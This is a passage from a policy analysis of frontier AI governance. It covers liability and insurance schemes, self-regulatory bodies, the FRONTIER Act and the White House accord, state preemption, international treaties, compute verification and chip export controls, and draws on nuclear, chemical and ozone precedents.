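These estimates cover different periods and limits, but their hundredfold range suggests that AI catastrophes would be hard to price, especially since engineers can model reactor failures better than AI failures.

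Trout proposed a similar scheme for AI in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). Frontier developers would be strictly and exclusively liable for certain serious accidents, up to a limit well above what they could pay alone, and would have to carry insurance. The shared layer would be harder to copy, because eight developers would each have to contribute $2 billion to match the nuclear scheme and $125 billion to cover a $1 trillion disaster. Investors might also abandon the whole industry after such a disaster, just as the payments came due. And if only the developer is liable, a customer who removes a model's safeguards has less reason to be careful.

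### Protection from lawsuits in exchange for audits

Some proposals would reduce developers' liability in return for outside checks or greater openness. The 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models, and given developers of certified models a defence against claims for injury or property damage. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced the same year, would protect developers whose tools are used by professionals such as doctors, if the developers published certain technical documents.

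Supporters argue that protection from lawsuits would give developers a reason to accept audits that most laws don't require. Developers would also know in advance what counts as careful, instead of learning it from a jury years later. And a certifier can demand changes before anyone is hurt.

Opponents point out that a certified developer gains little by fixing a danger the certifier didn't check for. If the developer chooses and pays its own certifier, it may get a lenient report like those pollution auditors wrote in Gujarat. Victims may get no compensation for harm the certifier failed to foresee. Lawsuits also force companies to disclose internal documents, which may stay secret if a certificate ends the case early.

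How much the public gives up under a liability shield depends on the size of the harm. In the $1 trillion example, liability made a $200 million precaution worth only $25 million to the developer. The public would gain by giving up that weak incentive if the certifier actually required the precaution. But the developer could pay for a $1 billion accident, so liability already gives it a strong incentive to prevent one, and a broad shield against injury and property claims would remove that incentive.

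A narrower law could treat the certificate as evidence of reasonable care but let victims contest it. It could also withdraw the protection from a developer that misled its certifier. Developers would have less certainty, so fewer might volunteer for audits. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for auditors and researchers who test models in good faith, which would encourage outside checks without excusing developers from paying for harm.

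## Who should regulate: agencies, industry bodies or private certifiers

Safety plans, audits and fines need an organisation that writes the rules, checks whether developers follow them and settles disputes. Legislators can give that work to a government agency, an industry body that an agency supervises, or private regulators that compete for clients under a state licence. They can also leave developers to police themselves.

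| Design | Expertise | Speed | Independence | Funding | Democratic control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government agency | Limited by public pay | Slow | From industry, fair; from politicians, poor | Taxes or fees | Most direct |
| Supervised industry body | Can pay market salaries and borrow company staff | Drafts quickly, but waits for approval | Depends on who sits on the board | Levy on the industry | Through the supervising agency |
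| Competing licensed regulators | Can pay market salaries if clients are rich | Can change methods quickly | Weak if developers choose and pay | Clients' fees | Through licence conditions |
| Voluntary self-policing | Best, since developers know their own models | Fastest | None | Company budgets | None |

### What the government bodies can do now

Three government bodies already do part of a regulator's job. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a standards body in the US Commerce Department. The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission, and the UK AI Security Institute is part of Britain's technology ministry. The staff figures below are public estimates from 2025.

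| Body | Staff and money | Power over developers | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | A few dozen people; up to $10 million from Congress in 2024 for its forerunner | None of its own | By agreement with each developer |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 people, many of whom work on other matters | The Commission can demand information, order a recall and impose fines | A legal right to evaluate models |
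| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff; about £66 million a year | None | By agreement, often before release |

The British institute has probably tested more unreleased models than the EU office or CAISI, but a developer can stop cooperating with it at any time. The EU office can insist on access, but it has to recruit testers on a civil service pay scale. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) uses $1 million a year as a benchmark for a good AI engineer's pay. At that salary, CAISI's $10 million would have paid for ten engineers for a year, with nothing left for computers.

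A new law could strengthen CAISI. A draft House bill of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would have established it in statute under a director chosen by the commerce secretary, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). But no American agency is now assured of much independence from the White House. Thomas notes that after the Supreme Court case *Trump v. Slaughter* the president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, so a regulator's attitude will change with the party in power, whichever part of government Congress puts the regulator in.

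Industry can capture an agency too. Until 2010, the US Minerals Management Service both collected royalties from offshore oil and regulated rig safety. The government broke it up after the Deepwater Horizon disaster, largely because those two jobs conflicted.

### An industry body under supervision

The most discussed American proposal of 2026 was a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), a private body that writes and enforces binding rules for its industry under an agency's supervision. Its model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises. Firms that sell securities to the public must join FINRA, pay for it and obey its rules. Congress has set up similar arrangements for the electricity grid and horse racing.

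Thomas first proposed an AI version in April. Google published its own, called "FARO", in June. In a personal essay on 14 July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for an industry-funded standards body with federal supervision and said he wanted it working by the end of the year. Three days later Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a regulator that would report to the SEC, and that the White House was reviewing the plan.

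Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, describe how Google's version would work. Developers would submit a model up to 30 days before release, and the body would test it for dangerous hacking, biological and deceptive abilities. Submission would be voluntary at first and become a condition of selling in the United States once the process had been shown to work.

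These proposals left most of the procedures undefined, and Thomas specifies them. For example, if the supervising agency wants developers to test whether their models deceive people, it asks the SRO for a rule by a fixed date. The SRO's technical staff draft the rule, its board votes on it, and the agency approves it or sends it back. If the SRO misses the deadline or proposes a weak rule, the agency can impose its own.

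The SRO depends on that last power, because an industry body left alone would serve its own interests best by writing one set of rules and then stopping. Today, different agencies hold parts of this power separately. The federal energy regulator can order the grid's SRO to propose a standard but can't punish an inadequate response, while the SEC can rewrite the rules of the bodies it supervises. Agency approval is also legally necessary, because American courts do not let a private body make binding law by itself.

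Once the rule took effect, SRO examiners would inspect each developer and its models, including those it uses only internally. They would try to settle any dispute by getting the developer to fix the problem. If that failed, the SRO would make a formal decision, which the developer could appeal to the SRO's board, then to the agency, and finally to a federal court. The SRO would impose lighter penalties, such as extra tests, while the agency could suspend a model or levy a large fine.

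The agency would also decide which companies the self-regulatory organization covers, because existing members might draw the boundary to suit themselves. Foreign developers would have to obey the rules but could not vote on them. American cloud companies could offer a foreign model only after it had met the same requirements, although a determined individual could still get access to one that had not.

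### Could the industry capture its own regulator?

One objection to an SRO is that the companies would be writing their own rules. Nguyen and colleagues compare it to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which rated securities for the banks that issued them. They also worry about "composition drift", in which board members who are supposed to represent the public may acquire conflicts of interest over the years and start to vote like industry members.

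Thomas's main safeguard is the board. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from industry, and he would give the new board a similar independent majority. Developers would elect the industry members together, so no company would have its own seat, and only the board could dismiss a member. A new independent governor would need the support of a majority of both the industry governors and the sitting independents.

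Independent governors may limit industry's control of the board less than they seem to. On a board of 22, the ten industry governors need only two of the independents to win a vote. Thomas wants industry governors to approve each independent candidate so that companies respect the people who judge them. That is a real benefit, but it also lets the industry governors reject the candidates most likely to resist them. The agency's veto doesn't solve this problem, because the agency can block candidates but can't put anyone on the board.

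He would also fund the SRO through a levy on companies that provide computing power, rather than direct payments from developers. Congress would set upper and lower limits on the levy, and no single developer could cut off the SRO's funding. But Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell much of that computing power, and they also build frontier models or have large stakes in companies that do. The minimum set by Congress would therefore protect the SRO more than charging computing providers instead of developers.

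Nguyen and colleagues would instead divide the work. Only funders outside the industry would pay to define "safe". Companies would pay for shared testing tools, and public-interest organisations would evaluate the models with them. Each developer would commit to funding and access in one multi-year agreement, so that it couldn't quietly withdraw either. This addresses conflicts of interest more directly, but someone has to raise the outside money every year.

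FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, was supposed to police dealers on the Nasdaq market, which it also ran. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that dealers in many leading Nasdaq shares almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide at investors' expense. The SEC investigated and in 1996 censured the association for failing to police the dealers. As a remedy, the association agreed to give outsiders at least half of its board seats and to separate its regulatory arm from the market.

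So a supervisor can repair a self-regulatory organization (SRO) that has been captured by its industry. But two academics found the problem, using price records that anyone could obtain. Outsiders have no comparable records for frontier AI, where most of the evidence is inside the companies, so an AI SRO would have to publish much more about its examinations than a financial one does.

### Competing private regulators

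In *Regulatory Markets: The Future of AI Governance* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that the government set the results it wants and license several private regulators to achieve them. Every developer would have to hire one, but could choose which. The private regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways to meet the government's targets. The government would check their results and revoke the licences of those that fell short.

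If the target were for a model to almost never help anyone make a biological weapon, one regulator might hire experts to manually test whether the model would give such help, while another might build software to monitor its use. Officials wouldn't have to know in advance which method was better. Hadfield and Clark think this approach would draw money and talent into inventing methods of regulation, which governments do slowly.

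Private certifiers that compete for clients can also gain by being lenient. In Europe, medical device makers choose and pay a state-approved private certifier. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse held a certificate from one of the best known, TÜV Rheinland, while it filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. When government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, hundreds of thousands of women already had the implants. The EU has since required unannounced inspections and supervised the certifiers more closely.

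Hadfield and Clark argue that the government must punish a private regulator that lets harm through. This works if officials can measure the harm. They could compare how often two regulators' clients leak customers' data, but if neither regulator's clients have caused a catastrophe, officials have very little evidence of which regulator is careless about preventing one.

California's SB 813 began as a state version of a regulatory market. Under its 2025 version, the attorney general would have approved certifiers, and certified developers would have received some protection from lawsuits. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) says new laws signed in California in the autumn of 2026 create a process for validating AI auditors. But a regulatory market also needs a rule that developers must hire an auditor, and SB 53 does not include one.

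The FRONTIER Act would create that duty. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in July 2026. As Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) explains, it has three tiers, each adding to the one below:

- Any developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations must report serious incidents and publish a report on each new model.
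- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework, register, and undergo an annual audit of whether it follows the framework.
- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending must also retain a licensed "independent verification organization".

The annual auditor checks whether a company kept its promises, while the verifier must judge whether those promises are good enough, which the bill defines as reducing the risk until a model's expected benefits outweigh it. A new under secretary in the Commerce Department would license the verifiers. A verifier would risk its whole business by approving a dangerous model, because the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the under secretary to revoke its licence if the models it approved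 turned out not to meet the bill's standard. The exception is when the verifier had spotted the problem and the developer ignored its advice.

The market for verifiers would be tiny, though. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the top tier would cover roughly five companies. A verifier that served all five equally would get 20% of its fees from each, which is more than many professions consider compatible with independence. If three verifiers divided the companies among them, at least one would have a single client. The bill requires verifiers to disclose their funding and show that they are independent, but it lets developers choose among them.

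The under secretary may also raise the thresholds but not lower them, so Congress would have to pass another act to lower the 10^26 threshold as training becomes more efficient.

### Self-policing under the White House accord

The White House chose a much lighter arrangement than Bessent's plan. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a one-page Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. According to Crowell & Moring, each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous behaviour during training and use, set up an internal team to check the monitoring, hire an independent outside auditor, and have a committee of independent directors oversee both. The accord says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn these steps into law. It has no enforcement mechanism, and Trump called it "morally binding", according to Baker Botts'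 *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

On 4 October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and the government's role. At its first meeting the group commissioned the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity, biological risks and control over models, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026).

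The companies accepted deadlines only on 3 December, more than two months after signing the accord. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January. They will also "aim" to have the board committees meet by 31 January.

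In 2023 President Biden's White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from AI companies, eventually 16 of them. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored the companies on public evidence that they had kept their word. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%. These scores may understate what companies did, since a company may have good security that it doesn't describe in public. But if outsiders can't check a commitment, a company can break it without their noticing.

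The accord may also break antitrust law, because its signatories are rivals who are to meet regularly and agree on standards for running their businesses. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development, according to Crowell & Moring. A self-regulatory organization created by statute would be exempt. Until Congress creates one, Thomas suggests, the president could sponsor a voluntary version under the Defense Production Act, which can shield such agreements from antitrust law.

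### Chemical makers and nuclear operators

Two industries have tried to regulate themselves after a disaster, with very different results. In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American chemical companies responded with a programme called Responsible Care. Members of their trade association had to adopt codes on matters such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies, and reported their own progress.

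Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They compared the toxic emissions of members and non-members between 1987 and 1996, adjusting for each plant's size and products. Dirtier companies were more likely to join, and members improved no faster than non-members. Some estimates suggest they improved more slowly. The association had not expelled any member for failing to comply, and King and Lenox concluded that without penalties, the programme attracted companies that wanted the good reputation without doing the work.

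In a later paper, *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), the economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger also found that the programme did not reduce air pollution, and estimated that members' plants polluted about 16% more than similar plants outside it. But their *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) found that membership cut accidents by more than two-thirds. One possible reason for the difference is that an explosion can wreck the company's own plant and kill its workers, while emissions mostly harm neighbours. None of these researchers could assign companies to the programme at random, so hidden differences between members and non-members may explain part of the results.

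The nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Teams that include staff from other companies' plants spend weeks inspecting a reactor and give it a confidential grade. The chief executives hear one another's grades at a private annual meeting, and a bad grade raises a company's insurance premium.

These sanctions did not always work. The political scientist Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes how INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the plant's owner did not reform. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission learned that control-room operators were sleeping on duty, and shut the plant. INPO then told the owner's directors that the company's management was to blame, and the company's top executives left.

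Reactors did become more reliable. The average American reactor had about seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year in the early 1980s, and later fewer than one. INPO probably contributed, but the Commission tightened its rules in the same years and operators gained experience. Because every American nuclear operator joined INPO, nobody can compare members with non-members as King and Lenox did.

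INPO sends inspectors to check its members, whereas Responsible Care at first relied on members' own reports and did not require outside certification until the 2000s. INPO also had the backing of a regulator that could close a plant. Just as important, nuclear companies believed that another meltdown anywhere would put them all out of business, and most were regional monopolies at the time, so they could teach a neighbour to run its reactor better without losing customers.

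AI developers have some of the same reasons to care about one another's failures, since the attack on Hugging Face led to investigations and bills that affected the whole industry. But they compete fiercely for the same customers and staff. The accord's outside auditors would make it stronger than early Responsible Care if they see enough and someone acts on their findings. The accord still lacks a regulator with the power to act when a company ignores bad news, as the owner of Peach Bottom did.

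### State laws and a federal floor

In the United States, choosing a regulator also means choosing between state and federal government. Federal law can override state law, which is called preemption. A federal "ceiling" stops states from setting stricter rules than Congress, while a "floor" sets a minimum and allows stricter state laws.

Companies want a single set of rules. Matt Schruers, who heads a trade association for technology companies, argues that conflicting state requirements burden small firms most. For example, he says, some laws make online services verify users' ages while others limit the personal data they may keep to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The argument is weaker for frontier AI so far, because California and New York have nearly the same requirements and the companies they cover are among the richest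 in the world. States have also acted while Congress has not. If Congress blocks them and then sets weak rules or none, nobody else in the country can fill the gap.

Attempts in Congress to block state AI laws have mostly failed. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withholding some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). An executive order can't repeal a state law, but pressure from Washington can still affect state legislation. In February 2026 the White House called a Republican's frontier AI bill in Utah "unfixable", and the bill did not pass the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's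 *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

The Great American AI Act, an earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan from June 2026, would have frozen state rules on developing AI models for three years. In a joint letter, 203 state lawmakers opposed the freeze. Some conservatives also disliked it, and Representative Chip Roy of Texas called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

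The FRONTIER Act replaced the freeze with a narrower limit on state regulation that had no end date. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers about catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reporting. They could still regulate how people use AI, and protect children. Rep. Trahan's office said the clause targeted the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026), OpenAI endorsed parts of the bill in September, the first time it had supported a federal audit requirement.

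In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, AVERI, an institute that promotes AI audits, praised the bill but asked Congress not to override state laws until the federal replacements were ready. The bill would give developers a year to publish their frameworks, so if preemption began on the day the bill became law, California's duties could lapse months before the federal ones applied.

The midterm elections of 3 November changed the negotiations. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that makes the federal standards a floor, which states may exceed, instead of a ceiling. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also require disclosures and audits when developers use AI to build new AI models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead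 without him. Broadband Breakfast reports that Ted Lieu, the incoming chair of the House Democratic caucus, would also reject a ceiling and is drafting his own bill on testing and audits. The text of Trahan's revision had not appeared by the end of November.

Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who decides whether a state law is "more protective" than a federal floor. A state might demand incident reports within three days but define incidents narrowly, while the federal rule allows 15 days and covers many more kinds. Each would be stricter in one respect. Congress could avoid years of lawsuits by comparing the laws duty by duty and making developers obey the stricter version of each, but developers would then have to follow more than one set of rules.

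Lau and colleagues calculate that Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats from January. That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to agree. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of both chambers, or about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators even if every Democrat voted for it. A federal law in 2027 therefore probably needs the president's consent. He prefers what he calls "self-policing", and AP reported on 4 December that lawmakers had still not agreed whether federal rules should override state ones. Until they do, states will set the binding American rules on frontier AI.

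## Agreements between countries and how they could be checked

American state and federal rules don't bind a developer that trains its model abroad and sells nothing in the United States. One country's rules may also fail because a rival country races ahead, companies move abroad, or people copy a model.

Suppose two countries each decide whether to hold back their developers. A country that gets ahead gains $300 billion, and the other loses the same amount. Each country that races also adds a 1% chance of a disaster that would cost each of them $20 trillion, an expected loss of $200 billion each.

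| | Country B holds back | Country B races |
|---|---|---|
| Country A holds back | Neither gains or loses | A loses $500 billion; B gains $100 billion |
| Country A races | A gains $100 billion; B loses $500 billion | Each loses $400 billion |

Each country is $100 billion better off racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if neither had. A treaty could change this by making the expected penalty for racing more than $100 billion. If inspectors would catch a racing country only half the time, the penalty would have to exceed $200 billion. But if racing added a 2% risk, a country would be worse off racing even without a treaty. Governments that disagree about the danger will therefore disagree about whether they need a treaty.

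Relocation is easier to deal with. A country can apply its rules to anyone who sells there, as the EU does, but those rules don't cover a company that uses its model only internally. A treaty would cover such a company if nearly every country with enough chips joined. Treaties can do least about copying, since no agreement can retrieve weights that people have already downloaded. Governments could still agree on how well developers must guard their weights and which models they may publish.

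### What countries could agree to

In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI suggested that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Under an AI version, each member country would declare its large data centres and training runs. Inspectors would visit to check these declarations and test the most capable models. They would report any discrepancy to a board of member governments, which could demand an explanation and then refer the country to a body able to punish it.

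*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes that an international organisation set minimum standards and check whether each country's own regulator enforces them. The organisation would certify whole jurisdictions, not companies or models. Member countries would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. Aviation already works partly this way. If a country's safety regulator fails an international audit, other countries may bar its airlines.

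Certification spares the organisation from inspecting every developer, and it gives governments a commercial reason to join. But the trade limits work only if the largest markets take part. If the United States stayed out, the other members would have to give up the leading AI products or abandon the rule.

Under mutual recognition, a more modest kind of agreement, two countries agree on how to run a test and who is qualified to run it, and each accepts the other's results. OECD members have done this for chemical safety tests since 1981, so a manufacturer needn't repeat a study in every country. For AI, it would save time for testers, who are scarce, and let governments learn from one another's results. But it would not oblige anyone to act on a bad result, and two governments that suspect each other of hiding a model's abilities are unlikely to trust each other's tests.

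An agreed pause or limit would do most to slow a race. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The institute thinks superintelligence built with present methods would probably cause human extinction. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and require owners to register any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations.

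A limit would give researchers time to learn how to control stronger models, but it would delay those models' benefits for everyone. If chips and training methods kept improving while the limit was in force, developers might also make a sudden leap when it ended. And a country that is behind may suspect that the leader just wants to keep its advantage.

### What inspectors could check

Training compute is easier to check than most things about AI because large training runs require a lot of equipment. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and developers might get 40% of that during training. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations would take about 29,000 chips running for 100 days. Including cooling and other equipment, the run would need roughly 40 megawatts of power, as much as a small town.

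| What to check | Method | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Compare makers' sales and customs records with what owners declare | Companies and governments hold many of the records, but no international body collects them |
| Data centres | Satellite images, power use and visits | Outside researchers already use satellite images; no AI treaty gives inspectors a right to enter |
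| Training runs | Re-run samples of the recorded training | Research |
| Location of chips | Time how long a chip takes to answer a signal | Early commercial use; protection against tampering needs more work |

Yonadav Shavit worked out how inspectors could check training records in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally store a digital fingerprint of the model weights in its memory. The developer would keep its training data, code and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would pick chips at random, match each fingerprint to a point in the developer's records, and re-run a short stretch of training to see whether it produced the same model.

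If 1% of a country's chips were working on a secret training run, a random sample of 300 chips would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of including at least one of them. But inspectors can sample only the chips they know about, so they also need a reliable count. If a country had a million chips and inspectors could account for 97% of them, the other 30,000 would be enough for a training run of 10^26 operations. The number of chips needed to cheat would fall each year as training became more efficient.

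A location check relies on the speed of signals in fibre-optic cable, which is about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most about 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of Singapore and can't be in China. A slow answer proves little, because the network may be busy. The chip also has to sign its answer with a secret key that nobody can extract, because otherwise a computer in Singapore could answer for it. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia will now require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are.

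*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025) concludes that governments could eventually check compliance in six largely independent ways, including security features in the chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and whistleblower programmes. Using several methods together is safer than using one, since a government that cheated would have to defeat them all. But the technical methods still need substantial research, and inspectors would have to protect trade and military secrets. Governments that wanted an agreement soon would have to rely mainly on sales records, satellites, site visits and informants.

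### Chip controls and the Megaspeed case

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. These controls are the best available evidence on how well a government can keep track of chips, though they aren't part of any agreement with China. The US government starts with a great advantage, because American companies design most of the chips and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the vast majority.

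Smugglers still get many advanced chips into China. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that they moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The width of that range suggests that nobody outside the smuggling trade knows the number to within a factor of ten.

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment and rented much of it to the Chinese company Alibaba, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. If each chip cost $40,000, including its share of the server, that would be about 115,000 chips, enough for four simultaneous runs of 10^26 operations each. In 2024, American officials began investigating whether Megaspeed had diverted chips to China. In May 2025 they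 asked Nvidia for its sales records, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026).

The Commerce Department did not put Megaspeed on its Entity List until 23 November 2026, 17 months after Nvidia had stopped selling to it. Companies on the list need a licence to buy controlled American goods. By the time Megaspeed was listed, a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive and a former Megaspeed executive had put the case in the news. The department had added nobody to the list since October 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors have not charged it. Eastland and Diaz report in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* that Alibaba also denies that its Singapore unit,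 which the department listed the same day, diverted chips.

Even the effect of the listing is disputed. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, thinks it changes almost nothing because the department left out a designation that would have extended the ban to foreign-made goods. However, Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* says that a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made, and that officials will now refuse Megaspeed a licence by default.

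Chinese developers could also get around the controls without smuggling, by renting restricted chips in other countries' data centres. The Commerce Department issued an interim rule against this on 16 November. New controls also require licences to ship high-end chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with exemptions for American companies. Malaysia said it would tell its data centres not to serve the listed companies. An inspectorate would depend on that kind of help, since American officials, unlike Malaysian ones, can't enter a Malaysian data centre.

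American policy on the controls has also changed. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. A treaty that offered chips as a reward for compliance would need steadier rules, because China would have little reason to accept inspections in return for a supply that the next president might cut off.

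### Nuclear weapons: from Baruch to the IAEA

In June 1946 the American diplomat Bernard Baruch offered the United Nations a plan to control atomic energy. An international authority would own or manage uranium mines and the plants that make bomb material, and would inspect all other atomic activities. No country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. It abstained when the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan that December, and the plan never took effect. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

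Under an AI treaty, neither side would want to move first. A country that is ahead in AI risks being overtaken if it stops development before inspections begin, while a country that is behind exposes its secrets if it admits inspectors first, and may get nothing in return. The two could exchange small steps instead, such as each declaring one data centre.

The IAEA, founded in 1957, had a narrower task. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the agency check their nuclear material. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. Inspectors count and weigh the material, seal containers, install cameras and compare their findings with the country's records.

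International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspections work well at declared sites and less well elsewhere. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme while the IAEA was checking its declared material. In 1997 the agency created the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit more places and take environmental samples, but countries may decline to join it. In North Korea, inspectors noticed in 1992 that the declared plutonium didn't match their measurements, but governments failed to stop the programme. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

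In March 1963 President Kennedy said he feared that by the 1970s "15 or 20 or 25 nations" might have nuclear weapons. Ten countries have built them, four of them before he spoke, and nine still have them because South Africa dismantled its own. The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably helped keep the number down, but bombs were also expensive, and the United States protected allies such as West Germany and pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon their programmes. Kennedy was also describing a possibility, so the gap between his figure and the outcome doesn't measure the treaty's effect.

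Advanced chips resemble the material for nuclear bombs in that few factories can make them and large stocks are hard to use unnoticed. But chips have millions of ordinary uses, and a stolen AI model, unlike stolen plutonium, can be copied for almost nothing. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also let five powers keep their weapons, and its inspections mainly cover other countries. The most capable AI models are in the United States and China, so an AI inspectorate would have to start with the countries best able to refuse inspection.

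The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles is a closer precedent for that task. The two rivals destroyed 2,692 missiles and inspected each other's bases. Missiles are much easier to count than training runs, though, and the treaty ended in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of breaking it.

### The Montreal Protocol

In 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer, by the end of the 1990s. From 1990 members could not import these chemicals from countries outside the treaty, and from 1993 they could not export to them. A country that stayed out would therefore lose suppliers and customers, and it would lose more of them as more countries joined.

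Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply. They also wanted money, and in 1990 the treaty's members set up a fund to help pay for new equipment and chemicals. Richer countries have since put more than $4 billion into it. China and India joined the treaty after the fund was created.

Members of the Montreal Protocol can tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers without negotiating a new treaty. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds vote is enough, as long as it includes majorities of both the richer and the poorer countries. The decision binds every member, including those that voted against it, about six months after formal notice. Members used this procedure in 1990 to turn the 50% cut in CFCs into a full phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 to bring the date for richer countries forward to 1996. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment that each country must ratify.

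Every UN member state has joined the Montreal Protocol, and the world has phased out about 99% of the chemicals it originally covered. In 2022 the protocol's scientific advisers expected the ozone layer to return to its 1980 level by around 2040 over most of the world and by around 2066 over Antarctica.

The trade limits proposed by Trager and colleagues resemble the protocol's. The protocol's voting procedure would suit an AI treaty even better. Members could vote to lower a compute threshold as training became more efficient, without waiting years for parliaments to ratify the change. They would still need a full amendment to control something the treaty had left out, such as the compute a model uses after training.

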